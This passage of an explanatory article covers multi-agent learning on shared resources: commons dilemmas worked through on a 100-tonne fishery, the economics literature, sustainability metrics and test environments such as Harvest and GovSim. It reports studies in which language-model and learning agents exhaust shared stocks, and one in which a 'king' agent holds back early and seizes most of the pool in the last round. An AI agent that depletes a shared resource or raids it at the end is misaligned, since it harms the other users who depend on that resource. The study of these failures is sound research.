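# Training multi-agent systems to preserve shared resources

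## What a commons dilemma is and how learning agents face one

A common-pool resource is hard to keep others from using, and each unit one user takes is no longer available to the rest. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are the usual examples. When several AI agents draw on such a resource and each learns to increase its own returns, the group can deplete the resource and leave every agent worse off. Training multi-agent systems to preserve shared resources aims to prevent this by changing what the agents learn from, what they can do to one another, or what access they have to the resource. This work began in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error alongside one another, and now also covers agents built on large language models.

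A commons dilemma is a situation in which taking more of a shared resource benefits the individual now and harms all users later. Most of the vocabulary comes from the economics of natural resources. The stock is the amount of the resource. Regrowth is the amount that renews in one period, and it depends on the stock, so a lake with no fish produces none. Over-harvesting means taking more than the resource regrows, which reduces the stock. Restraint is taking less than one could so that the stock lasts. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest harvest that regrowth can replace every period.

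Commons dilemmas are easy to confuse with public goods dilemmas, in which each member gains by leaving others to pay for something everyone uses. Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), separated the two by asking how hard it is to keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for the next. It is hard to keep people from using either kind of good, but a fish feeds only one household, while a weather forecast stays useful however many people hear it. People in a public goods dilemma are therefore tempted to withhold contributions, while people in a commons dilemma are tempted to take. Real systems often contain both, since somebody has to pay for patrolling the fishery. Both dilemmas can also arise without selfish designers. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, an early paper on distributed computing, showed that public goods problems can arise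 among programs built to serve a single overall goal, because each program has limited information.

### A fishery of 100 tonnes

Five fishers spend a year working a fishery that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they land their catch, and the fish left in the water double, up to the 100-tonne limit. GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents discuss and harvest a shared renewable resource, uses the same rule. If the stock starts at 100 tonnes and each fisher takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 double back to 100 before the next month. This combined catch of 50 tonnes is also the maximum sustainable yield. Leaving 40 tonnes would give regrowth of only 40, and leaving 60 would also give only 40 because the stock can't exceed 100.

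Small departures from 10 tonnes do a surprising amount of damage. The table shows the stock at the start of each month, assuming that the fishers split the remaining fish equally when there are too few for everyone's intended catch.

| Month | All take 10 | All take 12 | One takes 11, four take 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 98 |
| 3 | 100 | 40, then empty | 94 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 86 |
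| 5 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 38, then empty |
| 7 to 12 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Year's catch per fisher | 120 | 32 | about 63 for the one, 58 for the others |

The fisher who takes 11 ends the year with five tonnes more than the neighbours but 57 tonnes less than each fisher would have had with restraint. Over-harvesting has therefore left this fisher worse off, whereas in the usual account taking more always benefits the individual and harms only the group.

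The usual account of a commons dilemma is correct for a fishery that lasts one month. With no future catch to protect, each fisher does better taking 11 tonnes than 10, and better still taking 20, whatever the other four do. Game theorists call a choice like that dominant. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) say that in commons problems generally, taking is typically dominant over restraint, and even a clever agent that spots the trap cannot change the outcome alone. That claim is too strong for five fishers sharing a fishery for a full year. If the other four take 10 tonnes a month no matter what, the fifth also does best by taking 10, at least until the last month, so the incentive to take more before then must come from something else.

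Impatience can lead an agent to exhaust a shared resource. A discount factor, usually written γ, is the weight an agent puts on a reward one period away relative to the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a tonne next month counts as 0.9 of a tonne today. Suppose four of the fishers take their 10 tonnes each in January and the fifth takes the remaining 60, which ends the fishery. If the fifth fisher weighs all months equally, he gives up 120 tonnes over the year to get 60 now. But if his γ is below about 0.86, the 60 tonnes now are worth more to him than 10 tonnes a month for the year.

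A known end date can lead to overfishing even when no one is impatient. In December, the last month, there is nothing left to save for, so each fisher takes a full share of 20 tonnes. A tonne left in the water in November becomes two tonnes in December, but five fishers will split them, so the fisher who left it gets back only 0.4 tonnes and does better to take it in November. That makes November in effect the last month, and the same calculation applies to October. Repeated back to January, this reasoning leads five far-sighted fishers to take 20 tonnes each in the first month and empty the lake.

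The figure of 0.4 also shows the effect of distrust, with or without an end date. A fisher gains from leaving fish in the water only if the others don't catch them. Suppose the other four take 12 tonnes every month whatever the fifth does. The fifth can keep the fishery alive only by taking 2 tonnes a month, or 24 over the year, while the others land 144 each. The others would then be free-riding, which means benefiting from someone else's restraint while showing none. The fifth does better by overfishing too, which brings in 32 tonnes.

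### What a learning agent has to go on

A reinforcement-learning agent cannot initially do the arithmetic that the fishers above can. It has only a record of its actions and the rewards it received.

Researchers usually model the situation as a Markov game, in which several agents act in a changing environment and each receives its own reward. In the fishery, the state is the stock, an action is a catch, and the reward is the tonnage landed. All the catches, together with any randomness, determine the next state. Each agent may see only part of the state. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

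In this setting, the programmer chooses γ, which applies at each step, and can make agents impatient without meaning to. Even at γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent of its face value, and an episode in the apple-picking game of Perolat and colleagues lasts 1,000 steps.

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. This takes little computation and no communication. However, standard algorithms assume that the same action in the same situation keeps the same range of consequences, which is not true when the other agents are also learning. For example, an agent may learn that it earns more reward by leaving apples on the tree, but a thousand episodes later its neighbours may have become quick enough to take them.

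The third column of figures in the table shows a further difficulty. For five months in a row, the fisher who takes 11 lands more than a restrained fisher would. The first bad month is the sixth, and it is equally bad for the four fishers who showed restraint. A learning agent in that position gets higher rewards for several rounds before its reward drops, and the drop does not show what caused it.

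These algorithms can learn restraint when an agent is alone. Perolat and colleagues placed a single agent in a small orchard where apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby. If the agent picks every apple in a patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. The agent learned to pick at close to the best sustainable rate, because it could pick any apple it spared later. In a shared orchard, other agents could take those apples first.

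### Open access, patience and rules

Economists had worked through most of this before anyone trained an agent. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argues that fisheries yield no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing, because nobody can keep new boats out. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the average cost. If a month's fishing on the 100-tonne lake costs each boat the value of 5 tonnes, five boats sharing a catch of 50 tonnes make a combined surplus worth 25 tonnes, while ten boats sharing the same catch make none. The stock is healthy in both cases, so preserving a resource doesn't guarantee that its users benefit from it.

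The best-known version of the argument is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps the whole gain from one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. So each adds another, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Hardin was not the first to make the argument; Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that economists usually credit Gordon and his contemporary Anthony Scott, neither of whom Hardin mentions. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, makes the more serious criticism that Hardin blamed individual freedom and population growth in a limited world, when the problem is the absence of exclusive rights. The difference matters because Hardin's diagnosis leads towards coercion and Gordon's towards deciding who may fish.

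Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, use "open access" for resources that newcomers may start using as long as it is profitable, and "common property" for those with a fixed set of users. Gordon and Hardin were writing about open access. An experiment with four or twelve simulated agents, where no others can join, involves common property, and the theory for that case is less pessimistic but much more complicated.

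This line of work starts with *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), which models two users of one fish stock. Each chooses a catch based on the current stock and the other's expected behaviour. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) gives the solution in a convenient form. The stock left after fishing, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, becomes the next period's stock, in units where an unfished stock settles at 1. Each user values a catch by its logarithm, so extra fish matter less the more the user already has. If the two users managed the stock jointly, they would take a combined share of 1 − γα each period, where γ is their discount factor. As rivals, each takes (1 − γα)/(2 − γα).

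With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, joint managers take 55 per cent of the stock and rivals take 71 per cent between them. The stock settles at 0.45 under joint management and 0.29 under rivalry. More patience raises both levels, to nearly 0.50 and 0.33 as γ approaches 1, but it does not close the gap, at least for users who respond only to the current stock. As in November on the 100-tonne lake, the gap remains because a rival can catch some of the fish that a user leaves in the water.

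Amir and Nannerup confirm this by changing what the users can respond to. When both users must commit to a full schedule of catches at the outset, the over-fishing disappears and the result matches joint management exactly. A rival with a fixed schedule cannot catch more when the other user leaves fish, just as four fishers who hold at 10 regardless make restraint worthwhile for the fifth. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, showed that memory can also help. When users of the same fishery can recall past catches, each can threaten to return to rivalry if the other cheats. Such threats can hold catches below the level under rivalry, and for some values of α and γ they reach the joint optimum.

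In the basic fish war the stock never dies out, but it can if regrowth is a constant percentage. Under the formulas in Amir and Nannerup, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and growth of 15 per cent a period, joint managers take 10 per cent of the stock each period and it grows by about 3.5 per cent. Rivals together take about 18 per cent, and the stock shrinks by about 6 per cent each period towards zero.

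Even over-use is not inevitable, however. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) characterised the equilibria of games like the fish war, an equilibrium being a set of strategies from which no user gains by departing alone. They found that users need not over-exploit the resource and gave an example in which they under-exploit it. The users always end up with less than they could have had, though. Akao and Sorger prove that practically any smooth pattern of use, sustainable or ruinous, is an equilibrium of some such game. They construct the game to fit the pattern, so one can conclude little from the result about a particular lake. But it does show that self-interested users sharing a resource will not necessarily ruin it.

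Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, applied this kind of calculation to language-model agents. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, all well short of the strongest now available) drew on a shared energy reserve, each instructed to keep its own electricity service going. All three model families preserved the reserve while demand stayed within its peak rate of renewal, and depleted it when demand exceeded that rate. The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested users with γ at 0.95 would sustain the reserve. The agents' behaviour looked more like that calculated for users who care less about later rounds, and the researchers call them "impatient optimisers". The comparison shows that the depletion was a mistake even on selfish terms. It is less clear that the mistake was impatience, because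 the agents could not see one another's withdrawals, and an agent that distrusted the others or had misjudged the regrowth might behave in much the same way.

Those agents also could not talk to one another, as people sharing a resource generally can. Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes communities in Spain, the Philippines and elsewhere that ran their own irrigation systems and fisheries, some for generations. They made their own rules about who could take how much, watched one another, and punished offenders lightly at first. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes in her lecture, isolated and anonymous people over-harvested much as the theory predicts. They over-harvested less when they were allowed to talk, even though nothing they said was binding. Case studies of institutions that survived don't show how often such institutions fail, so this evidence supports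 little more than the claim that users often govern commons well, but that is enough to refute Hardin's claim of general ruin.

### From pastures to computing capacity

People have used the commons as a metaphor for very different problems. *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's book, lists applications to acid rain, the spending habits of the US Congress and the organisation of the Mormon Church. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, applied it to artificial agents. He argued that rational agents using a shared resource near its capacity will ruin it, and that agents in a distributed AI system would do the same. This is Hardin's conclusion, and Dutta and Sundaram showed, also in 1993, that it need not follow. Turner's remedies have held up better: conventions, privatising the resource, and coercion that the agents themselves agree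 to.

Later work has used several stand-ins for the shared resource, and they differ in ways that matter for what an experiment can show.

| Analogy | What regrows | Whom users can exclude | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | Grass, as long as the herd leaves enough of it | Nobody, in Hardin's telling; outsiders, where a village holds the land | Hardin's herdsmen never talk or make rules, and real ones do |
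| Fishery | Fish, from those left in the water | Strangers on a lake; hardly anyone on the high seas | Real fishers must guess at the stock and at how fast it renews |
| Orchard | Apples, faster where more apples remain nearby | Rivals, if an agent can drive them off a patch | A real apple tree bears again next year even after pickers strip it |
| Energy reserve | Stored energy, fastest at a middling level | Any user the operator disconnects | A real battery does not need charge left in it in order to refill |
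| Computing capacity | Nothing; the same capacity is there again next period | Anyone without an account or a quota | Over-use causes queues and failed requests, with no lasting loss |

The orchard and the energy reserve behave like commons because their designers gave them a regrowth rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they added stock-dependent renewal to a model of community storage so that it would have a measurable threshold. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it means that a good result in the orchard is evidence about agents facing that rule, and only indirectly about agents sharing a power supply.

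Computing capacity is the case closest to how people deploy AI agents, but it fits the definition worst. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language-model agents decide each round whether to request one unit from a system of fixed capacity. The agents often did worse than if they had flipped coins. But an overload in one round does not reduce capacity in the next, so there is no stock to preserve and agents gain nothing later by holding back now. Their problem is to avoid all asking at once, which is more like traffic congestion than overfishing. Computing becomes a commons in the full sense only when present use reduces what is available later, for instance if agents share a monthly budget or wear out the hardware. Even then, using less of a budget does not make it replenish faster. Exclusion is also far easier than at sea, because whoever runs the machines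 can cap an agent's use or cut it off, an option that Gordon's fishers and Hardin's herdsmen did not have.

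## Measuring whether a shared resource is preserved

A group's total reward does not show whether the resource lasted. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, trained simple learning agents on the 100-tonne lake. Agents that learned from their own catches emptied it in the first month and landed 20 tonnes each. In another version, every agent learned from the group's average catch, and half of all training actions were random. The lake then lasted all twelve months, but each agent landed only about 2 tonnes. By total reward, the agents that emptied the lake scored about ten times higher than the agents that preserved it. Both groups fell far short of the best shared policy, which yields 120 tonnes each.

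A high total catch is also an unreliable sign that the lake has been preserved. Suppose the five fishers each take 10 tonnes a month through November and 20 tonnes in December. They land 650 tonnes over the year, 50 more than a group that stays at 10, but they leave the lake empty.

### Four measures from the orchard

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, and proposed four metrics. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T is the number of time steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is agent i's total reward. The published figures are averages over many episodes.

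- Efficiency: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T
- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- Sustainability: S = Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a reward
- Peace: P = (NT − Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢₜ) / T, where Iᵢₜ is 1 if agent i is out of the game at step t and 0 otherwise

Efficiency is another name for total reward. The paper's text describes it as a sum, but its formula also divides by T, so comparisons between studies need to check which version each one used. With the division, the restrained group on the lake scores 50 tonnes a month and the group taking 12 each scores about 13.

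Equality, E, is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. The double sum adds up the differences between every pair of agents' totals, and E is 1 when all the totals match. The minimum depends on the size of the group. If one fisher out of five takes everything, E is 0.2, and if one out of two does, it is 0.5.

The sustainability measure is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so agents that strip an orchard early score low. On the lake, the average harvest month is 6.5 for the restrained group and 2 for the group taking 12 each. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) divides this average by the length of the episode, so perfectly even collection scores 0.5, the middle of the scale. That makes it easier to see that a higher score isn't always better.

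Peace (P) applies to games where agents can attack one another. In the orchard, an agent can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, and P is the average number of agents still in play. The fishers cannot attack one another, so their P is always 5. The orchard can still have apples when peace is low, because removed agents cannot pick them. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues saw sustainability rise as peace fell.

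Researchers still use all four measures. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) sensibly computes them from the environment's original rewards, even when the agents learn from altered ones. Any intrinsic reward, meaning one the designer adds to the environment's own, should also be left out, because otherwise a bonus for restraint would count as harvest.

### GovSim's measures

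*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim with a related set of measures. Two depend on a sustainability threshold, f(t), which is the largest combined catch in month t that leaves the next month's stock no lower than this month's. On the lake, the threshold is half the stock, so it is 50 tonnes when the lake is full and 20 tonnes when it holds 40. Below, h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and rᵢₜ is agent i's catch that month.

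- Survival time: m = the last month in which h(t) is above 5 tonnes
- Survival rate: q = the share of runs in which m = 12
- Total gain: Rᵢ = Σₜ rᵢₜ
- Efficiency: u = 1 − max(0, T·f(0) − Σᵢ Rᵢ) / (T·f(0)), where f(0) is the threshold for the full lake
- Inequality: e = the same formula as E above
- Over-usage: o = the number of catches with rᵢₜ > f(t), divided by N·m

Efficiency here is the year's catch divided by the most that the lake can sustainably yield, 600 tonnes a year, with the score capped at 1. The restrained group scores 1 and the group taking 12 each scores 0.27. Because of the cap, the group that raids the lake in December also scores 1. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) removes the cap and divides each round's catch by the best sustainable catch, so a value above 1 indicates over-harvesting. The group taking 12 each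 scores 1.2 in both January and February but still averages 0.27 for the year, so the monthly values are needed to detect its over-harvesting.

"Inequality" is a confusing name for a measure on which 1 means equal shares. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) uses the same name and letter for the Gini coefficient itself, on which equal shares score 0.

A more serious fault of the over-usage formula is that it compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. Five fishers each taking 12 tonnes a month would empty the lake in three months without a single catch above the threshold. The published figures probably come from a different calculation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 per cent over-usage for GPT-4o-mini agents that each took 20 tonnes from a full lake, which is well under the 50-tonne threshold but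 double an equal share of it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares each agent's catch with an equal share of the threshold, rᵢₜ > f(t)/N, and Bharadwaj and colleagues do nearly the same. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) instead measures overshoot for the whole group.

Survival can also refer to the resource's users. Rehm's agents each need seven units of fish a round and drop out for good when they can't cover a shortfall. When fish were plentiful and agents had no power to make rules, at least one member of the group survived to the last round in 72.5 per cent of runs, but every member did in only 52.5 per cent. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* counts survival time only until the first agent starves.

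### Maximum sustainable yield and the reserve gap

Survival time depends only on whether the stock stays above a very low floor. A finer measure needs a reference level, such as the stock that produces the most regrowth. This is called the maximum-sustainable-yield level, written S* below. In the lake, S* is 50 tonnes. When the fishers leave that much in the water, the lake gives its maximum sustainable yield, which is also 50 tonnes.

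Many models replace the lake's simple doubling with a logistic curve, where a stock S with capacity K and growth rate r regrows by rS(1 − S/K). Regrowth is greatest at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used such a curve for their energy reserve. With a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours and r = 0.733, S* is 30 kilowatt-hours and the maximum sustainable yield is 11 kilowatt-hours per round.

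They then defined the reserve gap, which is the average proportional shortfall of the stock below S*:

gap = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, S* − Sₜ) / S*

Here Sₜ is the stock left after the harvest in period t. A gap of 0 means the users never left less than S*, and a gap of 1 means they left nothing in every period. The measure adapts a ratio that fisheries scientists use to judge the state of a stock.

On the lake, the restrained group leaves 50 tonnes every month and has a gap of 0. The group whose members take 12 tonnes each leaves 40 tonnes, then 20, then nothing for ten months. Its shortfalls are 0.2, 0.6 and ten times 1, which average 0.90. The average would be 0.60 over only the three months in which anyone caught fish, so a study has to state whether it counts the empty months. It also has to measure the stock after fishing, because the fish that are left are the ones that breed. Using the stock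 before fishing would lower the average from 0.90 to 0.77.

The reference level, S*, falls when heavy use wears down the energy reserve's capacity. If capacity dropped from 60 to 36 kilowatt-hours, the minimum in the model, S* would drop from 30 to 18, and a reserve holding 18 kilowatt-hours would show no gap. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore interpret the gap together with the loss of capacity.

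A cruder alternative is the time until the resource runs out. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports it for Harvest, a grid-world test with the same regrowth rule as the orchard. Time to depletion fell early in training, as the agents learned to pick apples faster, and then rose to 500 steps, when the run ends. An orchard full of apples at that point gets the same score as one with a handful left.

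### Six ways to fish the same lake

The table shows the measures for six groups of five fishers, each starting with a full lake. Over-usage is per fisher, and the reserve gap counts empty months.

| Each fisher's monthly catch | Total catch | Average harvest month | Equality | Survival time | Over-usage | Reserve gap | Stock left in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 6.5 | 1 | 12 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
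| 12 | 160 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 11 for one, 10 for four | 293 | 3.5 | 0.99 | 6 | 87% | 0.68 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 6.5 | 1 | 12 | 0% | 0 | 90 |
| 10, then 20 in December | 650 | 6.5 | 1 | 12 | 8% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 18 in January, then 2 | 200 | 6.5 | 1 | 12 | 8% | 0.80 | 10 |

Four of the six groups have the same average harvest month, equality and survival time, although one keeps the lake at its most productive, one barely fishes, one destroys it at the end and one wrecks it at the start. Average harvest time can't distinguish them because its formula doesn't include the fish stock. Fishers who took nothing until December and then emptied the lake would even score better than the restrained group, with 12 against 6.5.

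The last group shows that fishers can survive while depleting the lake. It fishes the stock down to 10 tonnes in January and then takes exactly what regrows, so it survives every month, but the fishery produces only a fifth of what it could. The over-usage measure barely reflects this depletion because its threshold falls with the stock. A mistake in a single month would have left the fishers with nothing.

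A survival rate also counts a run as a full success when an agent raids the resource in the final period. In Borah's experiment, four language-model agents share a pool of money that doubles each round, and one of them, the "king", moves last and may take everything that remains. In surviving runs with two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. The reserve gap also understates such a raid because it is averaged over the year. It is only 0.08 for the December raiders, but their last closing stock of 0 clearly shows the raid.

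The reserve gap cannot reveal under-use by the timid group, which takes 2 tonnes a month. Any stock above 50 tonnes scores 0, so a gap of 0 can indicate either good management or needless under-use. Trained agents can under-use a resource, as the 2-tonne learners in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did, and so can language models. Curvo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sustained the lake for the full year with no over-usage, but at an efficiency of only 59 per cent. Their GPT-4o-mini agents had perfect equality but emptied the lake in a month.

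Equality is still worth measuring because the catch can be split unevenly even when the stock is healthy and the total catch is large. When Bharadwaj and colleagues cut the share of random actions in training from half to a tenth, the agents rewarded for the average catch sustained the lake's fish stock all year and caught 113 tonnes each on average, close to the best possible, but equality was 0.70. A reward based on the average gives agents no incentive to divide the catch evenly.

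The third group shows that over-usage per head, which is meant to identify who is responsible, can also flag fishers who are not. Four of the group's fishers never take more than 10 tonnes. But the fifth fisher's extra tonne lowers the stock, which brings an equal share of the threshold below 10 tonnes, so all five count as over-users from February.

Some papers combine several partial measures into a single score. *The Subtle Art of Defection* averages survival time, survival rate, gain, equality and the absence of over-usage into one figure for "system health". *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives survival time, survival rate and over-usage twice the weight of the other two, on the ground that they measure sustainability directly. If gain counts as a share of 120 tonnes, the group that wrecks the lake in January scores 85 out of 100 on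 the first scale and 90 on the second, so the extra weight on sustainability raises its score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues keep their measures of harm separate because any weights would be arbitrary and could conceal trade-offs, and this example supports their choice.

### What was possible, and what self-interest predicts

A reserve gap of 0.5 counts against the agents only if they could have avoided it. To determine whether they could have, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks using the same regrowth rules and available actions as their experiment. Both start from each user's discounted benefit, Uᵢ = Σₜ γᵗuᵢₜ, where uᵢₜ is user i's benefit in period t and γ is the discount factor.

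A social planner chooses one policy for all agents to maximise the sum of the Uᵢ. If the planner's reserve gap is zero, agents that depleted the resource could have preserved it. If even the planner depletes the resource, depletion by the agents is only weak evidence against them.

Under open access, each user maximises only its own Uᵢ, taking the others' policies as given. The benchmark is an equilibrium of that game, so it shows what self-interested users with a given level of patience would do. The term "open access" is imprecise here because no newcomers can join, and Akao and Sorger would call this case common property.

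The planner's policy is fairly easy to find by trying many candidates. The open-access calculation starts with a few candidate policies and solves the game among them. It then searches for a policy that would earn a user more against that solution, adds it to the list and solves again, repeating until the search finds no policy that would raise the user's earnings by more than about 5 per cent. Both calculations cover only policies that contribute, cut back and request in fixed proportions every round, so the result is an approximation that a more sophisticated policy could overturn.

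Results under open access also depend strongly on the agents' patience, γ. In the scarcer of the two main shortage conditions, the computed reserve gap is 0.58 at γ = 0.90, 0.33 at 0.92, 0.04 at 0.93, and 0 at 0.94 and above. Results for a single γ could make self-interest look ruinous or harmless, so a study needs to report a range of values.

There can also be more than one equilibrium, so a search that finds one does not rule out others. In a version of the lake with no end date and γ = 0.9, holding at 10 tonnes each is an equilibrium, because fishers that patient do better with a steady catch than with one large catch. But if four fishers each ask for the whole lake, the fifth gains nothing by holding back, so emptying the lake is also an equilibrium.

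Even a planner will order the raid that lands 650 tonnes if it maximizes only catch up to a known end date in December. The planner's calculation can therefore serve as a benchmark for preservation only if it has no end date or puts a value on the fish left over. Bharadwaj and colleagues set no end date. Their lake has only eleven possible states and eight catch sizes, so they could solve exactly for the best policy that all agents could share. Under that policy, with γ = 0.9, each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake.

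### What to report

A study needs at least four measures to support a claim that agents preserved a resource. The first is the stock left after each harvest, including the lowest and final values. The second is the reserve gap, with a statement of how it treats empty periods. The third is the total catch as a share of the planner's catch, which shows under-use, and the fourth is equality, which shows whether the catch was split unevenly. Survival rate is a convenient summary, but it can be calculated from the stock record. Studies should also report peace if agents can remove one another, and over-usage by role if some agents have more power than others. Agents can score well on all of these measures while holding back only because something forces them to, and detecting this requires separate tests of motive.

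The sample size for all these figures is the number of independent runs. Agents in one run draw on the same stock, and each month's stock depends on the month before, so neither agents nor months are independent observations. Five GovSim runs of twelve months contain 300 catches but only five outcomes. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario, and Curvo and colleagues repeated the original tests three times. A group with a true survival rate of 55 per cent would survive all five runs about one time in twenty, so five survivals out of five are not conclusive.

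For agents trained by reinforcement learning, each run has to include training a new group. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each trained group on 200 simulated years, but they trained only five groups per method. The resulting 1,000 years measure precisely how those five groups behave, but they provide only five cases for judging what the training method produces.

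## Building a test resource and running self-interested learners on it

A test of preservation needs a resource whose regrowth depends on the stock, because otherwise the agents have nothing to preserve. The stock must also be able to collapse, since over-harvesting does little harm if the resource always recovers. That harm must come later than the gain from over-harvesting. In at least some circumstances, an agent must also get more reward by harvesting more.

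*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies two learning agents in an early grid game called Gathering. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival for a while. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and less often when they were plentiful. This is good evidence about conflict over scarce goods, but it can't show whether agents preserve a shared resource, because the apples grow back on schedule however fast the agents pick them.

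### How Harvest works

Perolat and colleagues kept the grid, the apples and the beam but made regrowth depend on the apples that remain. This environment was the original version of Harvest.

1. The agents start on a map with patches of apples.
2. At every step, each agent sees a window of the map 20 squares deep and 21 wide, and chooses to move, turn, stand still or fire its beam.
3. An agent that moves onto an apple picks it and receives a reward of 1.
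4. The beam removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but one misses the chance to pick apples and the other has spent time aiming.
5. Each empty apple site regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it.
6. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the orchard resets.

Later versions keep the principle but use different probabilities. The table compares the original with the versions in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

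| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the original version of Harvest, an empty site with at least five apples nearby regrows an apple in ten steps on average, and a site with only one or two nearby takes a hundred. If a patch has one apple left, with twelve empty sites in range, and every agent leaves that apple alone, another appears after about 9 steps on average in the original version, 17 in the 2018 version and 84 in SocialJax. Agents that hold back therefore see a new apple almost ten times sooner in the original version than in SocialJax, so a training method that works in the original may fail in SocialJax.

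Hughes and colleagues also changed the beam, replacing the time-out with a fine that takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the agent it hits. A fined agent stays in the orchard and keeps picking, which matters a great deal when comparing results.

### Cleanup, a public goods test

Hughes and colleagues paired Harvest with a second game, Cleanup, in which apples grow in a field only while a separate body of water stays clean enough. Waste appears in the water with probability 0.5 at each step, and once it covers 40 per cent of the water, no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so agents are tempted to stay in the field while others clean.

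Agents preserve the orchard in Harvest by leaving apples unpicked, which even an idle agent does, whereas in Cleanup they have to act. Success in one game is therefore weak evidence of success in the other. Hughes and colleagues found that different changes to the agents' rewards worked best in the two games. Harvest is the relevant test for claims about shared resources that agents can exhaust.

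### Checking that the test poses a dilemma

Agents that strip an orchard may simply be bad at the game. Training one agent alone tests for this, because an agent with no rivals benefits from preserving its apples. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent learned to do so, on a map small enough that an agent moving at random sometimes strips it. Their main map for groups is much larger, and one agent cannot strip it alone, though several together easily do. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can learn restraint, but not that it could do so on the larger map.

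The other check is whether the individual's interests conflict with the group's. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term sequential social dilemma for a game that has this conflict and unfolds over many steps. In such games, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, because whether picking one apple is greedy depends on what else the agent does and how many apples are left. Researchers therefore choose one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, and compare their rewards.

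Leibo and colleagues defined the dilemma for two agents, and Hughes and colleagues extended it to any number. Write C(k) for what an agent earns by cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for what it earns by defecting. A game with N agents is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect: C(N − 1) > D(0).
- Cooperating together is better than being the only one who cooperates: C(N − 1) > C(0).
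- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate, which researchers call fear, or when most others cooperate, which they call greed, or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(k) and D(k) against k. As a small example, suppose each of the five fishers on the 100-tonne lake picks a monthly catch of 10 or 12 tonnes and sticks to it all year. The table shows one fisher's catch for the year.

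| Other fishers taking 10 | Year's catch from taking 10 | Year's catch from taking 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 48.0 | 44.8 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 39.2 |
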